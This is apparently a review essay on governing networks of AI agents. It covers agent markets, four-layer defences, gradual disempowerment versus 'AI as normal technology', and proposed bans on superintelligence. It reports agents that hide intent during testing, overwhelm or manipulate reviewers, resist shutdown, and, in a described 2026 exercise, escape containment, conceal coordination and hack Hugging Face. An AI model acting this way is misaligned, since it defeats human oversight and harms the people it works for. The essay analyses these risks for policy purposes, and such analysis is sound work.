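Tomašev and colleagues describe the same process in economic terms. Safety checks take computing time, so a careful agent may be slower and more expensive. Buyers who cannot tell which agents are careful will tend to choose cheaper ones, so careful agents lose business. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is a used-car market where buyers cannot recognise a good car and so will not pay a fair price for it.

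The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how quickly this could happen. Careless agents begin as 10% of a market, so there is one for every nine careful agents, and in each round their numbers grow 1.2 times as fast. After *n* rounds their share of the market is

1.2ⁿ ÷ (1.2ⁿ + 9)

After ten rounds, 1.2ⁿ is about 6.2 and careless agents make up about 41% of the market. After twenty rounds they make up 81%, even though no careful agent has become careless.

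The model can also include a penalty, with inspectors expelling some of the careless agents from the market in each round. If they expel one in ten, the growth advantage falls from 1.2 to 1.08, and careless agents still reach 19% after ten rounds. If they expel one in four, it falls to 0.9, and the careless share shrinks to about 4%. Expelling one in six exactly cancels the advantage, and expelling fewer slows the spread of careless agents but does not stop it.

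The advantage will vary in a real market. Careless agents sometimes fail, and customers who lose money will go elsewhere, so competition can discourage carelessness even without an inspector. It does this much less reliably when the losses fall on people other than the customer.

Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment on how selection affects AI agents. The agents faced a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit the strategies that had done well. Populations of Claude agents continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time, while GPT-4 populations started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini populations often fell below 60%. Selection therefore does not always reduce cooperation, and the agents' initial dispositions make a large difference. However, each population contained only one kind of model, whereas the fishing-boat argument is about a mixed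 population, where cooperative agents have to compete with others.

### General capability without a moment of arrival

Tomašev and colleagues add the concern that a network of agents could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, before any single model does. Under this patchwork AGI hypothesis, the network could be generally capable even if none of its agents is. Most people instead imagine that a company will build AGI as one model.

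This would happen through delegation. An agent that cannot do a task can pass it to one that can, buy the missing skill, or break the task into pieces that other agents can manage. The network can then complete more kinds of tasks whenever an agent with a new skill joins, provided the others can find it. Eventually the network might be able to do nearly everything people do. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that included people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if those people did only narrow or physical jobs for agents that set the objectives.

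The transition could be gradual, with skills accumulating one at a time. It could also be sudden if someone introduced a much better orchestrator, because the skills would already be in the network and the orchestrator would only have to combine them. Tomašev and colleagues think the transition might even happen without a central orchestrator.

A patchwork may come into existence without a release, so there may be no chance to test it beforehand, and nobody owns or can see the whole system. Tomašev and colleagues therefore worry that people might not recognise it straight away, and they suggest signs to look for. The basic sign is that groups of agents routinely solve problems that no member could solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. Observers could also track the hardest tasks that the best groups can complete, and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. A map of which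 agents communicate might show a stable group with unusually fast connections, which Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core". Since the change may be continuous, they recommend following trends as well as setting thresholds.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, the team described earlier, which wrote a financial report, did something that none of its members could do alone, but it was nowhere near generally capable. The map will also be hard to draw. Owners can copy, delete and restart agents, so an analyst may not know whether two points represent the same agent.

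One of the premises is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues pointed out that most models could not handle software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. The strongest models now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes it more plausible that a single model will become generally capable before a group of models does. This weakens the prediction more than the policy advice, because several generally capable models would also interact, and the safeguards are meant for that case too.

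### A market built for agents

Tomašev and colleagues think the best way to govern a network of agents is to design the market in which they trade. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues had set out the idea earlier in 2025 in *Virtual Agent Economies*, which calls a set of linked digital markets where AI agents do business with one another a "sandbox economy". In computing, a sandbox is a closed environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it.

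A sandbox economy may be designed deliberately or emerge by accident as agents become common. It may also be more or less *permeable*, meaning that events inside it and in the ordinary economy affect each other more or less easily. Tomašev and colleagues believe the world is heading for an accidental and highly permeable sandbox economy, which in practice means that agents take part in the human economy. Something like the Flash Crash could then spread directly from the agents' markets to everyone else's.

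A designed market could also address unequal bargaining power. Baronchelli describes a trial that Anthropic ran in December 2025, in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, Anthropic randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. People with weaker agents did worse on average but did not notice, and they rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as everyone else.

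In response to this kind of inequality, *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving each user an equal amount of a special currency, which their agent could spend on shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. Suppose two assistants are trying to book the same holiday apartment. One user cares a lot about being near the beach, so that user's assistant pays the other to give way, and the other can spend the payment on something its own user values more. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that equal budgets may not be enough, because a more capable agent will bid more skilfully. People without an agent would need some other protection.

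### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues do not expect any single safeguard to be sufficient, so they propose four layers.

The first is *market design*, which covers the rules under which agents meet and what they gain or lose by their behaviour. Agents would have identities and reputations, permanent records would show who did what, and circuit breakers would halt trading in an emergency. The market would also be divided into sections. An agent in the section for running code, for example, could call one in the section for retrieving data only through a slower, monitored gateway. This would make it harder for the network's capabilities to combine suddenly.

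*Baseline agent safety* sets the conditions for entry. Each agent would have to be aligned, resist malicious instructions from other agents, and run in its own sandbox. Authorised people would have to be able to stop the agent and any work it had delegated. Researchers who emphasise interaction therefore still need most of the existing work on single agents.

*Monitoring and oversight* would look for problems that the rules did not cover. Software would track signs of risk across the market, such as one group gaining control of much of the computing power. Independent human overseers would have the authority to investigate and intervene, and testers would attack whole groups of agents as well as individual ones. Some limits would have to stay secret, because agents could otherwise keep their activity just below them.

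*Regulation* would supply authority from outside the market. Courts could treat a coordinated group of agents as a single entity, as they do a company, instead of looking for the one agent at fault. Insurers would charge more for risky agents and refuse to cover the riskiest. Governments would prevent any owner or group from accumulating too much power and agree on international standards so that dangerous agents couldn't operate from countries with weaker rules.

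As in the criticisms of Drexler, the benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer misses one dangerous event in ten and the misses are independent, only one event in ten thousand will get past all four. If the same events defeat every layer, the four together will still miss one in ten. Tomašev and colleagues say that the failures should be largely uncorrelated, but their design uses AI systems to monitor trades, judge whether agents have fulfilled contracts and search for weaknesses. If those systems run on the same model as the agents they supervise, one deception might get past all of them.

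### Certificates, deposits, taxes and insulation

Safety certificates are meant to counter adverse selection. An independent body tests an agent and gives it a digitally signed credential, which a buyer's software can check before doing business. Buyers can then recognise a careful agent and pay more for it. In the earlier illustration, a premium that allowed careful agents to grow 1.2 times as fast would remove the careless agents' advantage completely. The credential is useful only if the buyer trusts the issuer and the test predicts how the agent will behave. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of a complex task cannot always be estimated in advance. Buyers also have little reason to pay for safety that mainly protects other people.

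Deposits address that problem by making the agent's side pay for harm. Before an agent takes on a high-consequence task, it must place a bond in escrow. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool. Deposits work best where harm is easy to detect, because a lower chance of detection requires a larger bond. Suppose an owner could save $100 by skipping a safety check. If the overseer would catch this one time in five, skipping the check loses money on average when the bond is above $500. If the overseer would catch it only one time in a hundred, the bond has to exceed $10,000, which some honest small businesses could not afford.

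Taxes are better suited to small harms that agents cause in large numbers. Sending a message costs almost nothing, so an agent can flood others with offers or repeatedly probe them for weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny charge for each interaction, modelled on taxes meant to calm high-frequency trading. At a tenth of a cent per message, an assistant that sends 50 messages to book a hotel would pay five cents, while one that sends 100,000 offers to wear down a seller would pay $100. The charge would also fall on agents that exchange many messages for good reasons, such as checking each other's work, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that it has downsides.

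They would tax other harms more directly. For example, an agent adding material to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of it were redundant, because redundant material makes everyone else's searches less accurate and more expensive. It would pay little if the material were new and verifiable. But some duplication is useful, so each kind of database would need its own way to estimate what new information is worth.

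*Insulation* would limit the damage if these incentives failed. Tomašev and colleagues would separate the agents' market from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would receive outside data through approved gateways, and people would check the agents' payments, code and messages before these took effect outside the market. A separate currency would add another barrier, since regulators could supervise its exchange for ordinary money.

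Agents are valuable because they can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do something useful could also carry a failure out of the market or help a dangerous system escape. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem and do not claim to have solved it. They write in *Virtual Agent Economies* that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", and instead propose a market in which people define, monitor and control every channel. They would begin with narrow uses to learn which controls work.

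Human checking would be the first of these controls to come under strain. If agents requested a million consequential actions a day and each took two minutes to review, the market would need more than 4,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm its reviewers or manipulate them.

### Who would keep agents inside

These rules need an authority that can keep agents in the market. Otherwise the owner of a careless agent can trade elsewhere, without a deposit, a tax or a certificate. Businesses may be happy to deal with such agents because the service is cheaper and other people bear most of the added risk. *Virtual Agent Economies* points out that no single actor controls how permeable the market is. Permeability depends on what everyone does, so reducing it is itself a collective action problem.

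Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many owners might join the market willingly, because agents inside it could verify each other's records and would have a process for resolving disputes. They add that governments could bring in the rest by making it illegal to do business with unregistered agents. An agent that broke the rules would lose its credentials and therefore its customers.

This answer is better than it may first appear, because banks, shops and platforms can simply refuse to deal with an agent, as they already do with people who cannot prove who they are, and nobody has to confine it. But this only works on agents that need something from a law-abiding business. Agents in an influence campaign have nothing to sell and may need only website accounts. Hammond and colleagues add that open-source agents may be difficult to restrict after release, and that the people and infrastructure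 behind a multi-agent system can be spread over many jurisdictions.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an authority strong enough to enforce the rules would also be worth capturing. Powerful people or a patchwork AGI could disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. The paper suggests having several independent overseers, and licensing private auditors and insurers to compete in certifying agents against public safety goals. It also says that the governors must remain "accountable and incorruptible", but does not explain how to ensure this.

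Bariach and Law compare the agents' situation to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live in constant strife until they give up some of their freedom to a common power. Baronchelli thinks a single ruler is unlikely, and that a few large platforms will probably govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Baronchelli would prefer to divide powers among different institutions, as financial markets do, and proposes judging any arrangement by whether a person harmed by something many agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

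Many of these measures still need development, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend supervised trials first. Agents might manage the electricity grid of a university campus, a city's fleet of delivery vehicles, or the water supply of a farming district. These trials could show whether deposits and taxes change how agents behave. Excluding agents would be much easier in a trial than in an open economy, because a university can decide which agents to let in.

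## Two views of what happens when people delegate more to AI systems

A university that lets AI agents run its electricity grid can take the job back if the trial goes badly. Researchers disagree about whether a whole society could take back its work after delegating most of it to AI. Some think people could gradually lose control even if no AI system misbehaved, because competition would keep pushing them to delegate more. Others think AI spreads slowly enough for people to correct mistakes with existing tools, such as safety regulation, liability and competition between firms.

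### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told a well-known story of losing control in this way in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins when software companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and settle disputes. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers, sometimes including the chief executive.

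The most automated firms make deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with one another. Construction, utility and materials companies link up with factories whose robots can build almost anything, until the group can operate without outside input. Critch calls this group the production web. One member develops software that does engineering, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

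In Critch's scenario, people can still object at this point, but they lose their ways of doing so one at a time. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so it is hard to bring an antitrust case, which usually rests on harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the firms' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The firms keep producing and eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people, unlike machines, need.

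Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms. Those economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. The ending is the same each time, because the pressure to produce more does not depend on which firm or profession is automated first.

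Critch calls this a *robust agent-agnostic process* and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone may wander off and catch up later, but the group still arrives. It can be easier to persuade everyone to eat elsewhere than to hold back one person. By the same reasoning, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may achieve little. Critch still wants people to do that work, but also to reduce the competitive pressure by finding more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other.

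In the discussion that followed, critics asked where the harm would come from if the systems were aligned. They argued that an aligned firm would also automate and trade quickly, but would use its wealth as its shareholders wished, and they would want enough oxygen to survive. If oxygen were running out, an aligned chief executive would surely tell the board. Critch answered that the boards would have given up regular check-ins because these made their firms slower than their rivals. Each board would prefer everyone to slow down, but they would fail to agree on this, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

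Critch also pointed out that alignment is a matter of degree and that small departures can accumulate. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners want and the losses multiply, only about 37% is left after 10,000 decisions (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). But an owner who reviewed the results after every hundred decisions would lose only about 1% before correcting the problem. The story therefore depends mainly on owners stopping their checks and not resuming them as conditions get worse. That could happen, but it is a much stronger assumption than the assumption that firms will automate.

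### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a more general argument that does not assume a self-contained economy of factories. They think economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well mainly because they need people. Voting and boycotts are visible ways to influence these systems, but the systems' dependence on human labour and cooperation may matter more. If AI does the work, that dependence ends, so strikes have little effect, and voting and boycotts become weaker too.

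In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms have a reason to produce those things. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and workers moved to other tasks, but AI may compete with people at almost all mental work.

This need not make anyone poorer at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%. Workers' total income still rises by two thirds, from 60 units to 100. Kulveit and colleagues call this smaller share of a larger economy *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute* if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

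Culture has also depended on people to spread it, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas, so an idea might eventually spread without healthy human followers. A small example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and people found that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in other companies' models.

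States depend on their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue need less from their citizens and are often less accountable to them, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be in a similar position. It might also have automated police and soldiers, which would be less likely than human ones to refuse an order. The oil comparison is only suggestive. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, although it still needs its people's work.

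Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI profits and distributed the money, citizens would come to depend on the state as it stopped depending on them. Similarly, a government that regulated culture to protect people from manipulative AI would gain power over what they could say and read. Both remedies use one institution to correct another, but AI companies can use their profits to influence all of these institutions through lobbying and advertising. This can happen without anyone planning it, even while each AI system does what its user asked.

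The argument assumes that AI eventually becomes good enough to replace people in most of these roles. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still did an important part of the work, institutions would continue to need them.

### Individuals and institutions

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas ask whether cheap, divisible agency would favour institutions, and there is a good reason to think it would. A company already divides planning, knowledge and action among its directors, managers and staff, and it has records and reporting lines to connect them. It can add an AI planner to one department without changing the rest. A person can use the same planner, but has to explain the situation and judge the advice alone.

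For example, an insurer with 10,000 disputed claims could assign an agent to each one and use what it learned from one dispute in all the others, while a claimant would have only one agent and one dispute. That agent could still greatly help someone who could not afford a lawyer, so cheap agents might make individual disputes fairer while giving the insurer more power overall. People may also misjudge how well their agents serve them. In the Anthropic trial that Baronchelli describes, people with weaker agents got worse deals without noticing.

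AI systems made of separable components could also change institutions from the inside, because their owners can use them to replace people one role at a time. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and those people can refuse to act. If they are replaced gradually, no single replacement has to look like a transfer of power, so there may be no obvious moment to object.

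### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest statement of the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They claim that AI's largest effects will take decades, and that people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Calling AI normal does not mean they think it will be unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

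"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing an AI method from building a product with it, and both from changing how organisations work. The last step is usually slow. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until their owners reorganised them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

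Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to require good performance on less important tasks before they trust AI with important ones.

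One view is that a person should not have to approve every action an AI system takes, because reviewers would end up approving actions without checking them, or less careful competitors would win. Its supporters would rather use audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers and strict limits on what each system can access, and make its actions reversible where possible. They accept that AI may keep becoming more capable, but they think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. More and more human work would then consist of telling AI what to do and controlling it.

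Critch's story depends on competition punishing caution, and Narayanan and Kapoor offer self-driving cars as a counterexample. Of four leading companies, Waymo was the most cautious and had the best safety record, while Cruise lost its licence, Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Tesla faced lawsuits. Many older industries had races to the bottom, which ended when regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. They admit that this approach has worked badly for social media, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. An economy of interacting agents may have the same problem.

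Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that safe components can prevent misuse. An attacker might use AI to find a company's employees online, read their public profiles and write each one a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself, and their purpose is visible only in the attacker's orchestration code. They therefore put most of their trust in defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and secure browsers.

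This is also why they oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning rules that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Such rules would leave fewer companies supplying the models that everyone uses, so a flaw in one model could affect thousands of applications. Enforcement would also have to become harsher as models became cheaper to train. They also criticise plans for developers to run large multi-agent "AI organizations" alongside ordinary ones, and would prefer to put agents inside existing organisations.

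Their analysis excludes military AI, which they say needs separate treatment. This is a serious omission in assessing gradual disempowerment, because much of the argument about the state concerns who controls its soldiers and police.

### How they read the events of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It answered Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought AI was dangerous enough to justify restricting what companies could release. American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

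They call an intervention *extraordinary* to the extent that it acts before there is evidence of harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They think such measures would achieve little, because competitors can match the strongest models within months. They also cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software on the grounds that criminals would use it. Courts and later governments reversed most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

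Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new tool without first reorganising a company. They think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and they call governments' efforts to better protect them "underwhelming". Their alternative to extraordinary measures therefore depends on work that governments have mostly not done.

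In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) added that the framework is correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself in a rapidly accelerating cycle, which Narayanan is "not losing sleep over". The condition matters because AI already does part of the work of developing AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list an August essay arguing from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Such results go out of date quickly and cannot support a forecast that covers decades.

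Impressive new models do not by themselves refute the view that AI is a normal technology, because the view depends on how people and organisations take up models, not on the models being weak. In September 2025, after many people had found GPT-5 disappointing, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that this disappointment was a poor reason to accept the view.

### Evidence about delegation

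The employment figures count against any claim that AI had already replaced much of the workforce by the spring of 2026, but they help much less in deciding between the two views. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete, so both sides expected wages to rise at this stage. Employment figures also don't show who makes the decisions. A bank could keep all its loan officers even if they approved whatever the software recommended.

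A better measure would be the share of agents' work that people review and how often they change it. Anthropic's managed teams don't require approval for a lead agent's programs by default, but this shows only what the product allows. Customers may still check the results afterwards.

Both sides expect people to approve a smaller share of individual actions, so a decline would not show which side is right either. The important question is whether audits can replace approval. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions and an auditor checks 1% of them at random. If 500 of the actions are harmful, the auditor has a 99% chance of checking at least one of them. If only five are harmful, the chance is about 5%. Audits are therefore good at finding common problems, but preventing rare disasters requires safeguards that work before an action takes effect. An auditor must also be able to recognise a problem,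 which is difficult if each decision looks reasonable and the harm lies in the overall trend.

People have taken tasks back from automated systems or limited what they can do, although the best-documented cases predate 2026. Regulators revoked Cruise's licence, and stock exchanges introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010. These cases show that people can reverse delegation when a failure is sudden and public and somebody has the authority to act. But nobody in either case gave up a profitable system that was working as intended, and preventing gradual disempowerment might require that.

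Delegation will probably also become harder to reverse over time. Most of the companies in Marshall's survey needed weeks or more just to switch from one model to another, and a company that wanted to give the work back to people would have to find people who could still do it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it does.

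### How each side answers the other

Defenders of the normal-technology view would say that proponents of the disempowerment argument underestimate how work changes. When machines make a task cheap, people move to tasks that machines cannot do, including new ones. In a July interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan predicted that AI would do any task that people can specify precisely. He expected people to keep the work that cannot be specified precisely, such as deciding what to do next, because too many unforeseen things can go wrong.

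That is a large amount of delegation for a technology described as normal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* similarly objects that the view seems to involve AI gradually replacing people in much of what they do. The two sides may agree more about where AI is heading than their language suggests. They disagree more about whether people would have real authority in the work left to them. Lead agents already decide some of what to do next, but a person still chooses the task.

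Kulveit and colleagues have a strong reply to the argument about speed. The process they describe is gradual by definition, so evidence that AI spreads over decades does not contradict it. Slow change gives people more time to respond, but this helps only if they want to respond and their institutions still act on their wishes. A country that held back might also fall behind, so that the most powerful economies would be in countries whose people had the least influence. Companies have good reason to avoid AI that makes costly mistakes, but people can be disempowered even if AI makes none, so the argument from market discipline is also weaker here.

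Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the use of probabilities to justify restrictions. Critch wrote in 2024 that, in addition to other dangers, there was a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable set of cases for estimating this risk. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that Critch's figure is a personal judgement, but so is their own confidence that the worst outcomes are unlikely. The lack of data therefore favours neither side and is a reason to collect some.

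### Limits on delegation or stronger defences

People who fear gradual disempowerment want to reserve some decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in certain fields, and restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. They would also tax AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation. They expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", since people have a reason to evade any rule that forbids a profitable use of AI. In the longer term they hope for stronger democratic processes and for AI delegates that represent people faithfully.

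Reserving a role for a person will do little good if that person only signs what the software has prepared. Human soldiers and officials restrain a government because they can refuse, and because the government cannot easily do without them. A law that reserves a role for a person would therefore have to give them enough time and information to disagree, and prevent the institution from bypassing them.

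Legislatures could apply the same idea to the state. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring the US government to get approval from Congress before using AI in certain high-risk ways. Congress cannot foresee and regulate every design choice, but it could examine a particular system and reject it. This would make delegation by the state an explicit political decision, at least for the largest systems.

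Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Governments would protect whistleblowers, build early-warning systems, require companies to report incidents and fund research on how people actually misuse AI. They would also help the organisations least able to defend themselves. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest rewards for finding security flaws in the systems of schools and hospitals, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these measures would be useful whichever view is right.

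In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that similar events could go unreported in Europe unless regulators interpret the law in light of its purpose. It finds the same risk in two other cases from 2026, including a breach of an Australian government health portal.

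Even a complete reporting system would miss gradual disempowerment, because there might never be an incident to report. Kulveit and colleagues propose regularly measuring indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI contributes to drafting laws. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to monitor how people use AI, and they treat better evidence as a policy goal in its own right. Governments could collect these figures without restricting any system. The figures would be easier to interpret if collection started while people still did most of the work.

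## The view that some system designs should not be built

Some researchers and politicians want governments to ban certain AI systems or allow them only under licence, whereas better statistics and stronger defences would leave developers free to build any system they liked. Such a rule is a *design restriction* if it applies because of how a system works internally, regardless of its use. Several of the best-known proposals instead restrict what a system can do, and the difference matters when a system has many parts.

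### When testing cannot show that a system is safe

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that testing, the usual way engineers find out whether a machine is dangerous, will not work for very capable agents that plan far ahead. An agent trained by reinforcement learning tries to earn as much reward as it can. People can withhold the reward, so a capable agent has a reason to remove their control if it can. Cohen and his colleagues think long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive, because anyone who might switch the agent off is an obstacle to its goal.

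Such an agent also has a reason to behave well during testing. Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the agent can tell that the test offers no real chance to escape control, but a test that does offer a real chance is itself dangerous. Suppose 10% of the agents submitted for testing are dangerous, and harmless ones always pass. If dangerous agents pass one time in ten, an agent that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If they recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, that chance is about 9.5%, barely lower than the 10% before testing.

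The Hugging Face attack partly supports this argument. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, tried to hide their coordination, and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions. So the exercise itself led to the break-in. But people found out what the agents had done, which suggests that tests can still reveal a lot about agents at this level.

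A misleading test result matters most if nobody can undo the consequences. A carmaker can recall cars with faulty brakes, but if an AI agent has copied itself to computers its owner cannot reach, the owner may be unable to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor would normally want evidence of harm before governments impose drastic restrictions. Supporters of a ban reply that the first clear evidence of this kind of harm might come only when the damage can no longer be undone.

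The case for forbidding riskier designs also depends on how much benefit people would give up. Suppose the world is worth 100 units a year now, and would be worth 200 with every kind of AI, or 180 with only bounded systems such as Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI. If the riskier designs have a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that leaves nothing, allowing them is worth 200 × (1 − *p*) on average, so forbidding them is better if *p* is above 10%. If bounded systems brought the total to only 120, forbidding the riskier designs would be better only if *p* were above 40%.

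These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the ban works and the permitted systems are safe. But it explains why people who want bans put so much effort into alternatives. Bengio, who is developing Scientist AI, is also one of Cohen's co-authors.

### Planning, autonomy and generality

Cohen and colleagues would prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Such an agent compares plans by how well it expects them to serve a goal over a long period. A chess program also plans, but only to the end of the game. They draw the line at long-term planning because they expect sufficiently capable agents of this kind to have both a motive to resist control and the ability to conceal it. Because tests may not identify the dangerous agents, Cohen and colleagues would also require developers to report what they are building and strictly control the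 resources needed to build such agents.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face reviewed agent products and research and concluded that the risks to people rise as users hand over more control. They rank systems by autonomy. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue. At the highest level, it can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They call this level fully autonomous and argue that such systems should not be built.

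Below the top level, a developer has decided in advance what the system can do, even if the model decides when to do it. A fully autonomous system can give itself new abilities, so nobody can list everything it might do. Mitchell and her co-authors think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks, since people keep some control.

Their evidence supports the claim that giving up control adds risk, but it is less clear that the risk jumps at the point where they would forbid development. Ordinary coding agents routinely write and run code, so whether a system is fully autonomous depends almost entirely on which constraints count. Anthropic's managed teams would probably count as semi-autonomous because they cap the number of open threads, but a similar team built from the same models without limits could be fully autonomous.

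Autonomy also differs from size. *Position* (2025) argues that regulators should look at the sequences of actions an agent takes on its own, not at how much computation went into its training. A small model that acts for a week without supervision may do more harm than a much larger one that answers a single question.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He thinks such a system could replace people and would be very hard to control. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be brilliant at its task, but it is narrow and takes no actions. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. Aguirre calls systems that lack at least one of the three properties Tool AI, and he thinks people can get most of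 what they want from them.

The obligations on a developer would therefore increase with the number of these properties a system has. Aguirre would also cap computation at 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it, until countries agreed to raise the limits. This proposal leaves developers more choice than Cohen's. For instance, a company could build a general and intelligent system and have people approve each action.

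### Bans on superintelligence and its precursors

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill itself sets a somewhat higher threshold, requiring a system to beat people in most domains or tasks.

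A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only after somebody had built it. The bill therefore also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that could lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six of them and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one. The ban would include systems that a company uses only internally.

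The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. According to Stan, the bill's official summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs that can subvert shutdown commands. Each trait would either make a system harder to contain or speed up the arrival of a stronger one.

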